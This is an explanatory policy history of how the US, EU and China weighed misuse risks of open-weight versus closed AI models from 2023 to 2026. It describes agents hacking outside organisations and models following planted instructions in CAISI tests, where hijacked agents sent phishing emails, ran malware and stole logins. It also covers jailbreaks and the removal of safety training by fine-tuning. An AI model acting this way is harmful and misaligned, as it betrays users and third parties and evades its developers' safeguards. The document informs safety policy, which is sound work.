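# How governments weighed the misuse risks of open-weight and closed AI models, 2023–2026

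## 2023 to January 2025: the United States chooses monitoring over restriction

### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model on vast numbers of examples. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, even without the code or training data. It is closed if the developer keeps the weights private and offers access only through an app or a programming interface. Since 2023, governments have had to decide whether publishing weights makes misuse, especially help with weapons and cyberattacks, likely enough to justify restricting publication.

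Developers of both open-weight and closed models usually train them to refuse dangerous requests. The developer of a closed model can also filter requests and answers, watch for signs of abuse, ban accounts, fix a weakness after someone finds it and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. These safeguards work because every request passes through a service that the developer controls. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on their own machine, where the developer cannot monitor or block its use.

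The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, gave the fullest American account of the difference between open-weight and closed models in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It describes how developers who release a model's weights also lose control over what the model becomes. Users can change an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further, at a small fraction of the cost of building one. This accounts for much of the value of open weights, but it also makes built-in refusals easy to remove. The agency cited *BadLlama* (2023), in which Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 and kept its performance. Users also trick closed models into giving forbidden answers,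 but the developers of those models can respond in ways that do not work reliably once the weights are public. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted state-affiliated actors who were using ChatGPT for cyber operations, partly because the model sat behind OpenAI's own interface. But the agency also noted that these actors had used a closed model even though open ones existed.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, because even if a hosting site takes the files down, anyone with a copy can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party who could halt the distribution. Very large models are somewhat easier to control because they tend to run in commercial data centers, where legal demands are easier to enforce than on a laptop.

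Governments weighed several benefits against these losses. Researchers outside the big companies can examine open weights directly for flaws and bias, and outside auditors can check a developer's claims. A start-up can build on a published model instead of renting one from a supplier that may also be a rival and may cut it off. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines without sending records to anyone. Any organization with a copy can keep using it whatever the developer later decides. NTIA expected open weights to increase competition more among products built on models than among the makers of the most advanced models, because published weights do not supply computing power. Meta alone expected to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the request for a national AI research resource was $2.6 billion over six years.

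### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 (Federal Register 2023) defined the government's working term, "dual-use foundation model." This was a model with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and a wide range of uses, which performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer supplied it with safeguards against those uses, so the definition depended on what people could make a model do. It applied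 to both open and closed models.

The order used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to determine which models developers had to report. Compute is a rough sign of capability, but a developer can estimate it before the model exists. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in between eleven and twelve days and the biological threshold in about seventeen minutes.

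Companies above the threshold had to tell the government their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. They did not need permission to publish. The president postponed the decision on open weights. In section 4.6, he acknowledged both substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and send him a report with recommendations.

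The consultation began in February 2024 with NTIA's request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*. In announcing it, NTIA's administrator, Alan Davidson, described the accessibility of open models as both the source of their promise and a serious risk. The agency received 332 comments and held two public events, and it based its findings largely on this input. The findings carry less weight for future models, because commenters could supply arguments and published research about existing models but very little measurement of future ones.

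### The marginal-risk test

Most of the disagreement about open weights is about what to compare them with, which NTIA addressed early in its July 2024 report. Marginal risk is the risk that open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already create. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was (1) greater with public weights than with a similar closed model, (2) greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from models too small to meet the order's definition, and (3) added by future models beyond the risk from those already in circulation. The third condition matters most when the proposed remedy is a ban on publication, because a ban does not affect existing copies. Commenters as different as Meta, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security supported this approach.

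To see how the test works, suppose a developer plans to publish a model that could guide someone with a master's degree in a relevant science through making a weapon.

- *Closed models.* If closed models have the same knowledge but filters and account bans stop nearly everyone who asks for it, publication adds a good deal. If people get past those filters with little effort, it adds much less.
- *Other tools.* If the new model only gathers what this person could find with a search engine in a week, the added risk is small. It is larger if the model corrects mistakes and fills in what the public sources leave out.
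- *Models already published.* If the person can already download something as good, stopping this release protects nobody.

If closed models resist misuse, web search is much less helpful than a new open-weight model, and no model already published is nearly as capable, then releasing the new model carries marginal risk by all three comparisons. The government then has to choose a response.

For that stage, NTIA printed a grid in an appendix, as an illustration only. One axis shows how much training a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, and the other shows how hard the materials are to get. If the master's graduate can buy the materials from a specialty supplier without legal restriction, the grid lists two responses: restrict access to that class of model, including its weights, or restrict the materials. If only heavily regulated suppliers stock the materials, the listed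 response is to do nothing. If an average adult could manage the task, the response is to restrict models even when the materials are heavily regulated. Oddly, the grid leaves out the three comparisons. It covers who could make the weapon with the model, but not who could have made it without the model. NTIA left subject experts to judge "additional assistance" and gave no figure for how much is too much.

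The test can also fail when each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one published. An official who compares them one at a time may never find a reason to object, even if the small increases add up to a large one. NTIA partly addressed this problem by warning that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one, but it did not say which earlier model should be the fixed baseline.

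### What NTIA found on weapons and cyberattacks

NTIA stated that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift, meaning useful extra help, with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what people could already find on the internet. This is the most categorical sentence in its discussion of public safety and one of the least supported. The endnote cites no test, only a possible counterexample, Google's protein-structure program AlphaFold. Shortly before, the agency had said it was unclear how the information from open models compared with that from closed models and search engines, citing *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a red-team study by Mouton and colleagues (2024) at the research organization RAND. The safer reading of the evidence in mid-2024 is that nobody had demonstrated uplift, which is a weaker claim than saying there was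 none.

The agency worried more about future models, especially those trained on confidential or specially selected data and those much better at multi-step reasoning. It also singled out biological design tools, programs that help scientists design proteins or genetic sequences. These tools can produce something new, whereas chatbots mostly repeat existing information, and some have only hundreds of millions of parameters, far too few to meet the order's definition. The Johns Hopkins center pointed to Evo, an open-weight biological design tool. Within a month of its release, others had fine-tuned it on protein data from a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that others may still add a capability that a developer leaves out of a published model. However, NTIA noted that information may not be the highest barrier. A would-be attacker still needs materials, laboratory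 equipment and practical skill, and the law already forbids the attempt.

The cyber findings were more tentative. NTIA judged the marginal risk unclear and thought it varied with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. It expected the largest near-term effect in phishing and other ways of deceiving people, rather than in automated break-ins. Attackers already had free tools such as Metasploit, a widely used kit for testing and exploiting software weaknesses, and might see little reason to rebuild their methods around a language model. Defenders could also use open models to find the same flaws an intruder would look for, and could run them on sensitive data they would not send to an outside company. These judgments concerned the models of mid-2024, and the agency did not present them as lasting.

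The report's firmest finding of marginal risk concerned sexual abuse images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent. NTIA concluded that open models had raised this risk above that of closed models and older tools, because they let people produce such images quickly and in large numbers. But the models responsible were small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator discussed in this section of the report, has 860 million parameters, so a restriction on dual-use foundation models would not have covered it.

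### Three options and a cycle

NTIA considered three policies. The government could restrict the publication of weights through bans, export controls, licenses or staged release. It could leave publication unrestricted for now, while continuing to evaluate the models and building the ability to respond. Or it could accept openness, perhaps promote it with subsidies and procurement rules, and trust industry and researchers to manage the risks.

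Restriction might keep dangerous models from criminals and hostile states. It would also hamper safety research and push talent and investment abroad, and it would achieve little if other countries with capable developers kept publishing model weights. Some commenters added that the First Amendment might protect the sharing of weights, as it has protected some software code. A hands-off policy would burden developers least but leave the government poorly prepared to understand or respond to a new danger. Monitoring would cost the government money and burden companies that had to disclose information. The agency chose monitoring, and one reason it gave was that a ban would cut off the evidence needed to decide whether a ban was justified.

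The recommended program was a cycle of three steps. Officials would first collect evidence by supporting research and encouraging audits of advanced models, or compelling audits where they had the authority. For each risk, they would keep a file with indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses. They would then evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with the thresholds and measuring how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. They would also keep revising their definitions, because numerical ones become outdated quickly. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was too small to count as a dual-use foundation model, already outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Finally, they could act by restricting access to a class of models or by intervening further along the path to harm, for example with controls on physical materials or better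 filters against phishing emails.

NTIA set a high standard of proof for restriction. Indicators had to cross their thresholds in such a way that the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, and limits on access to models should rest on significant evidence of risk. In July 2024, NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. In practice, this settled the matter in favor of publication, because developers could publish models until the government had enough evidence to restrict them.

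### The objection from irreversibility

Developers cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them, so waiting for evidence of danger is riskier than it is when a mistake can be corrected afterwards. NTIA admitted that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future releases, and that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might emerge only after its release.

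NTIA proposed monitoring closed models, which were the most capable, because it expected similar abilities to appear in open-weight models within months or years. If government testers found a dangerous ability in a closed model, the government would have until open-weight models caught up to decide what to do. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". The US AI Safety Institute, a new Commerce Department body, was already planning to test leading models before and after their release.

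This answer holds only if open models lag behind closed ones by longer than a government needs to act, and the commenters disagreed about the length of that lag. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put it at about a year and a half. Unlearn.AI, a company, put it at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, estimated that it had shrunk from about 28 months for GPT-2 to eight or ten months for GPT-3.5, while Meta and the research group EleutherAI thought that nobody could estimate it reliably. The NTIA report took nine months from the order that commissioned it, longer than the shortest of these estimates, and it imposed no rules. The agency also stated that the federal government did not have the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks. The answer is sound as a plan, but in 2024 it depended on testers, thresholds and legal powers that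 mostly did not exist yet.

### The January 2025 export rule

NTIA had also raised the danger that rival states would build on American open-weight models and so get around the limits on selling them advanced chips. Six months later the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), wrote the first American controls on model weights and aimed them at closed models. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) announced them on January 13, 2025, together with controls on advanced chips. According to the law firm WilmerHale's guide, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the rule was meant to make it harder for US adversaries to develop advanced models.

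The weights rule covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting duty. Another law firm's summary, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, explains that sending such weights to any foreign destination required a license unless an exception applied, and that officials would presume approval for eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and denial for everyone else.

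The rule exempted published weights. Export law has long treated technology as "published" once it is available to the public with no limits on sharing it further, and the bureau applied that principle to AI models. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, quotes the bureau's reasoning that the economic and social benefits of publication without a license "currently outweigh the risks". NTIA had reached the same conclusion, also only for the present. The exemption meant that a developer might need a license to send the weights of a very large closed model to one customer abroad, but could post the same weights for the whole world without one. If the aim was to keep the strongest closed models out of foreign hands, *The Open Weight Paradox* goes too far in calling the rule largely symbolic for such reasons, because the developers of those models had commercial reasons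 not to publish them. But the rule deliberately placed no limits on open-weight models.

The rule was never tested. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and the bureau stopped enforcing it in the meantime. Officials argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, by the law firm Steptoe.

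President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The rescission removed the basis for the reporting duty and the mandate under which NTIA had worked. It did not cancel NTIA's recommendations, which were advice to a president and had no legal force, and no official document appears to adopt or reject them by name. The new administration continued to leave open weights unrestricted, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. But the monitoring program, with thresholds that might eventually have triggered a restriction, was no longer backed by a presidential order.

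## 2024 to 2026: the European Union exempts open models up to a risk threshold

### Two tiers of duties

The European Union adopted binding rules, the AI Act, in June 2024, while NTIA was still preparing its advice. The Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, like those behind chatbots. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties unless their models are capable enough to count as a systemic risk. The Act does not ban the publication of weights or require permission for it.

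The lower tier covers every general-purpose model. The Act's definition of these models sets no compute threshold, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Under Article 53, its developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

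A developer who releases the model under a free and open-source license, and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use, is exempt from three of these five duties. Article 53(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, removes the two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) removes the need for a representative. The copyright policy and the training-data summary are still required. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, the exemptions exist because open models help research and economic growth, and because publication already provides much of the transparency that the documentation is meant to provide. But published weights reveal little about the training data, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

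The upper tier covers models with systemic risk. Article 51 places a model in this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that they do once training compute passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American reporting threshold. Open-source models in this tier lose their exemption, so all five duties apply to them. Article 55 also requires developers to test the model, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model from intruders. According to the recitals, transparency and an open license are not sufficient reason to excuse a developer from these duties. This follows from the logic of the exemption, since being able to inspect a model's weights does not stop anyone from using it in a cyberattack.

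The Act has a separate exemption for AI systems, which combine a model with other parts, such as a user interface. Article 2(12) excludes open-source systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under the prohibitions in Article 5 or have transparency duties under Article 50, such as those for chatbots and deepfakes. If a programmer publishes an open-source tool that sorts holiday photos with a downloaded general-purpose model, the programmer has no obligations under the Act for the tool, but the model's developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary. *Open source and AI*, a guide by the consultancy inno3, conflates the two exemptions when it calls the exclusion of open systems largely formal because those two duties remain, since the duties apply to models rather than systems.

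### Which licenses count as open

To qualify for the exemption, an open-weight model must have a license that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without payment, according to the European Commission's guidelines, which guide enforcement but do not bind the courts. A license that restricts use to research or non-commercial purposes does not qualify, nor does one that requires companies to get a further license once they have a certain number of users. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 has such a requirement for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so the smaller Llama 3.1 models are open-weight but do not meet the Commission's test.

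The developer also may not make money from access to the model. The Commission's definition of monetization includes advertising on the only site that hosts the model and collecting users' personal data for anything except security. The developer may charge for optional support.

Some safety measures are compatible with an open license. A developer may verify users' identities before a download if the checks do not discriminate, for example by country of origin. The license may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate. These terms give the developer a legal claim against anyone who breaks them, but no technical means of stopping them.

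### Two models on either side of the line

For standard language models, the European Commission's guidelines offer a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes. The factor of six comes from the operations needed per parameter for each token, roughly two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

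Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and reported that it had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Meta's own figure and is nearly four times the threshold.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. The Commission offers its formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Applying the formula to DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count would give about 6.0 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold, but most of those operations never took place. Using the 37 billion active parameters and the reported 14.8 trillion training tokens gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold.

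The guidelines also allow a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours. At the speed and 50% utilization that the Commission assumed for a similar chip, that is about 5 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, but even doubling the assumed speed leaves the total just under 10^25.

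Both models are now old, but they show why critics object that a compute threshold misses efficient models. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 roughly tied with Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and scored 90.2% against 73.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. V3 used less than a tenth of the training compute, so the presumption covered only Llama, the weaker model. The counting rules add to the problem, because a developer who trains a small model on a larger one's outputs need not count the compute that trained the larger model. The developer must count the compute used to generate those outputs, unless the outputs are publicly accessible.

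The Commission can answer that compute only creates a presumption. It can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds listed in Annex XIII of the Act, including test results, the size of the model and its number of users. Independent experts on the Act's scientific panel can alert it to a model. This is a good answer for closed models, whose developers can add safeguards after a designation, but a weaker one for open-weight models. A developer that has not crossed the compute threshold does not have to notify the Commission in advance, and when the designation rests on Annex XIII, the extra duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer. By then, other people may have copies of the weights that the developer cannot recall.

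The opposite problem is that an open-weight model a year behind the leaders could leave the upper tier while remaining just as useful to an attacker. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is no longer among the most advanced. The European Commission accepts that this standard rises over time, but it does not accept safeguards as a reason for removing a model from the tier. The Act compares models with the current frontier, whereas NTIA's marginal-risk test compared them with what an attacker could already use.

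### Who is responsible for a modified model

Compute also determines whether someone who modifies a published model takes on a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they normally become a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If they cannot know or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other. Someone who exceeds the limit with a systemic-risk model also takes on the upper-tier duties.

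For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Removing the safety training from an earlier Llama model cost less than $200, so a person who does the same to a newer model will almost never become a provider. The rule measures how much new training a model has had, which is a reasonable sign of new capabilities but not of lost safeguards. The Commission justified the rule by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the original developer should foresee smaller modifications, including the cheap removal of refusals, and plan for them before publishing the model.

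### Safety duties after the weights are public

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how to do that planning. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way to show compliance. The code's safety and security chapter applies to systemic-risk models and names four risks that developers must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Developers test the model, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and release it without waiting for approval, sending a report to the Commission's AI Office at the same time.

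The chapter has no separate set of rules for open weights. It asks for safeguards that suit the way the developer releases the model and that withstand attacks, including fine-tuning. Some of its examples still work after publication:

- Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.
- They can give other companies tools for filtering requests and answers.
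- They can watch public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse.

Other examples, such as filtering requests, limiting access to approved users and keeping logs, work only on the developer's own service. The chapter also lists training the model to refuse certain requests, which users can undo, and keeping the weights private at first, which no longer helps once they are published.

Read strictly, this standard is demanding for open-weight developers. If fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals to share dangerous knowledge, the developer should remove that knowledge or withhold the weights. But developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office can only challenge them afterwards.

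The security rules are more lenient. Developers must protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them, and not at all if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The second exemption resembles NTIA's comparison with models already in circulation, but it affects only how well developers must guard their weights.

Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025. Companies that do not sign must show that they comply in some other way, and the European Commission warned that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

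### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the model rules until August 2, 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the powers it gained then. It can demand information, test models, and order a developer to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall order could make a developer stop offering a model for download, but it could not retrieve the copies others had made.

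Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients. She said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the safety questions covered theft of models, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, where open-source developers have no exemption.

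The best-known cases concern closed models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. By November the Commission had asked both companies for more details (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). As of early December 2026, there was no public record of the Commission designating an open-weight model as a systemic risk or ordering restrictions on one. The EU was testing Chinese open-weight models, but *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) described this as part of its preparation for AI-enabled cyberattacks and mentioned no action against the models' developers.

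The lack of cases is weak evidence about the risk, because enforcement is new and the staff is small. The AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people in September 2026, according to a New York Times report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In November, Uuk described an open letter in which three civil society groups urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' statements about compute. Open weights make these checks only partly easier, because anyone can count the parameters in a published file, but the number of training tokens still comes from the developer.

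The 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus left the model rules in force. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. They also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, effective December 2, 2026. NTIA had found its clearest marginal risk from open models in this area. The ban does not depend on training compute, and Article 2(12) does not exempt open-source systems from the Act's prohibitions. The ban can therefore cover systems built on small image generators that fall below both the American and European compute thresholds.

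The Act applies to developers anywhere if they offer a model in the EU in the course of business, even for free. Under the European Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as offering it there, and the provider is the developer, not the repository's host. But a foreign developer whose model qualifies for the open-source exemption needs no representative in the EU, so the Commission has no local contact for the copyright duties that remain. A developer can also clearly exclude the EU in its distribution terms. If a European company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties.

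## 2025: the United States and China promote open models while Britain studies safeguards

### DeepSeek and national competition

On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump rescinded the 2023 order, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. Until then, American officials had mostly compared open-weight models with closed models, search engines and earlier releases. R1 made them ask whose models the rest of the world would build on if American companies kept their best weights private.

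R1 strengthened two arguments for publication. The first is that restricting American models would achieve little against misuse if developers abroad kept publishing theirs. NTIA had already warned of this, and now a Chinese company had published a strong reasoning model that anyone could download. This argument works only if the foreign model is about as useful to an attacker as the American one that a government might restrict. The second is that a country gains influence if foreign companies and researchers depend on its models, which would favor publication even if a new model made misuse easier. The policies of 2025 relied mostly on the second argument.

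R1 also affected policy in China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, China then gave higher priority to AI as a source of economic growth and encouraged its use nationwide. Chinese institutions also began to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely, and in February 2025 they launched a network they described as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

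### The American AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. AGORA, a public database of AI policies, has the full text under the title *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The administration first argued that open models benefit start-ups, businesses and researchers, benefits NTIA had also listed. It added that open models could become global standards in business and research, which gave them "geostrategic value." It wanted those standards to be American models "founded on American values."

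The administration said the decision to release a model openly was "fundamentally up to the developer" and promised a supportive environment for developers who chose to do so. Most of the actions it ordered concerned computing power. Agencies were to help create a market where start-ups and academics could buy computing time without long contracts, expand researchers' access to private companies' computers and models, and write a new national research plan. The administration also told NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. A year earlier, NTIA had recommended monitoring open models for signs that the government should restrict them.

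The administration's support for open models surprised some observers. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) called it a possible opportunity for countries like Britain. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared. Competition with other countries could have been a reason to restrict open weights, as it was when NTIA considered the danger of rivals building on American models, but in 2025 the administration decided that gaining influence mattered more.

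In a separate part of the plan, the administration warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It ordered the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the new name of the US AI Safety Institute, to test advanced models for these risks in partnership with their developers. It also ordered CAISI to examine foreign models for hidden flaws and malign influence.

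The Action Plan's section on open models does not mention misuse, and its section on national-security testing does not distinguish between open-weight and closed models. The plan does not specify what should happen to a model's release if CAISI finds that the model gives substantial help with a weapon. It supports gathering some of the same evidence as NTIA's monitoring program, but sets no thresholds that could lead to a restriction.

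The administration expected the risks in American frontier models to preview what foreign adversaries would soon have. NTIA had similarly treated closed models as a preview of open ones, but the administration applied the idea to adversaries' capabilities, not to what an American developer might publish.

The best protection against biological misuse of open models in America's AI Action Plan is in its biosecurity section. Research institutions that receive federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that check the requested sequences and verify their customers. This could stop an attacker whatever model they used, even if they had removed its safeguards. Most cyberattacks have no equivalent checkpoint because the attacker does not need to order physical material. For those, the administration proposed sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities,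 which helps defenders respond but does not limit what an attacker can do with a downloaded model.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Of the American models, only gpt-oss was open-weight. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and other agencies.

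The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), GPT-5-mini also cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar results, despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices.

CAISI then tested two kinds of attack. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants malicious instructions where an AI agent will read them, such as in an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as the American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details. In jailbreaking, a user words a forbidden request so that the model answers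 it. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

These large differences mainly show how well each developer had protected its models, not how much risk publishing the weights added. If a company builds an email assistant on R1-0528 and wants to keep it safe from outsiders, better training by DeepSeek would directly reduce the risk of hijacking. But a criminal who downloads the same model for help writing malware can fine-tune away its refusals and needs no jailbreak. Cutting the 94% to 8% would slow down a casual user but give little protection against someone willing to modify the weights. CAISI itself noted in a 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that users who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are.

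The comparison also mixes downloaded models with models available only through their developers' services. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights instead of using the company's service. This is the right way to study an open-weight model, but CAISI could not download GPT-5 or Opus 4, so some of the difference may come from safeguards outside those models. Separate results for the open-weight gpt-oss would help, but CAISI's published summary gives combined figures for the American models.

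Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." The evaluation gives companies good reasons not to choose DeepSeek, including the finding that its models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. It is much weaker evidence about marginal risk, because CAISI did not measure how much more an attacker could do with DeepSeek's weights than without them. CAISI proposed no limits on publishing or downloading the models when it announced the results.

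CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek found that downloads of the company's models from sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. A later CAISI evaluation, of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking, suggests that American developers could compete. In the month after its release, Kimi had only 10% as many downloads from the platform Hugging Face as DeepSeek's R1 had in its first month, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. By those figures, gpt-oss had about twice as many first-month downloads as R1, or more.

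### China's support for open source

China's support for open models predates DeepSeek. The State Council, China's cabinet, made "open source and openness" one of four basic principles in its 2017 national AI plan. By 2025 Chinese companies were publishing some of the world's strongest open-weight models, and the government presented open source as a benefit that China could offer other countries.

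China promoted open models in its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs published on July 26, three days after the American plan. The fifth of its thirteen points calls for cross-border open-source communities, secure sharing platforms, and lower barriers to using AI. It also calls for a compliance system and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, and limits the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources. The plan does not define "non-sensitive", which leaves room for future controls without committing China to any.

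The plan addresses misuse separately in its tenth point, which proposes risk assessments, emergency responses and ways to trace AI services. Tracing does little once someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, and the plan proposes no other measure for that case.

In August the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), by the Chinese government research institute CAICT, describes the policy's aim as spreading AI throughout society and integrating it deeply into the economy, which open-weight models make easier.

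The most direct official discussion of misuse came on September 15, in version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee and China's computer emergency response center released it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. It names two:

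- Flaws in a published model can spread to the many products that others build on it.
- Open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models."

The second risk, that criminals could retrain a model, is the misuse problem that American and European officials had been discussing. The only proposed response is to do more to assess how flaws spread from base models. That addresses the first risk but not the second, because criminals can retrain a base model that has no flaws.

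The framework's section on weapons, which covers all models, warned that terrorists might obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, including through systems that retrieve documents to answer a question. It recommended excluding sensitive material on these subjects from training data. This is one of the measures in the EU's code that still work after a model's weights are published.

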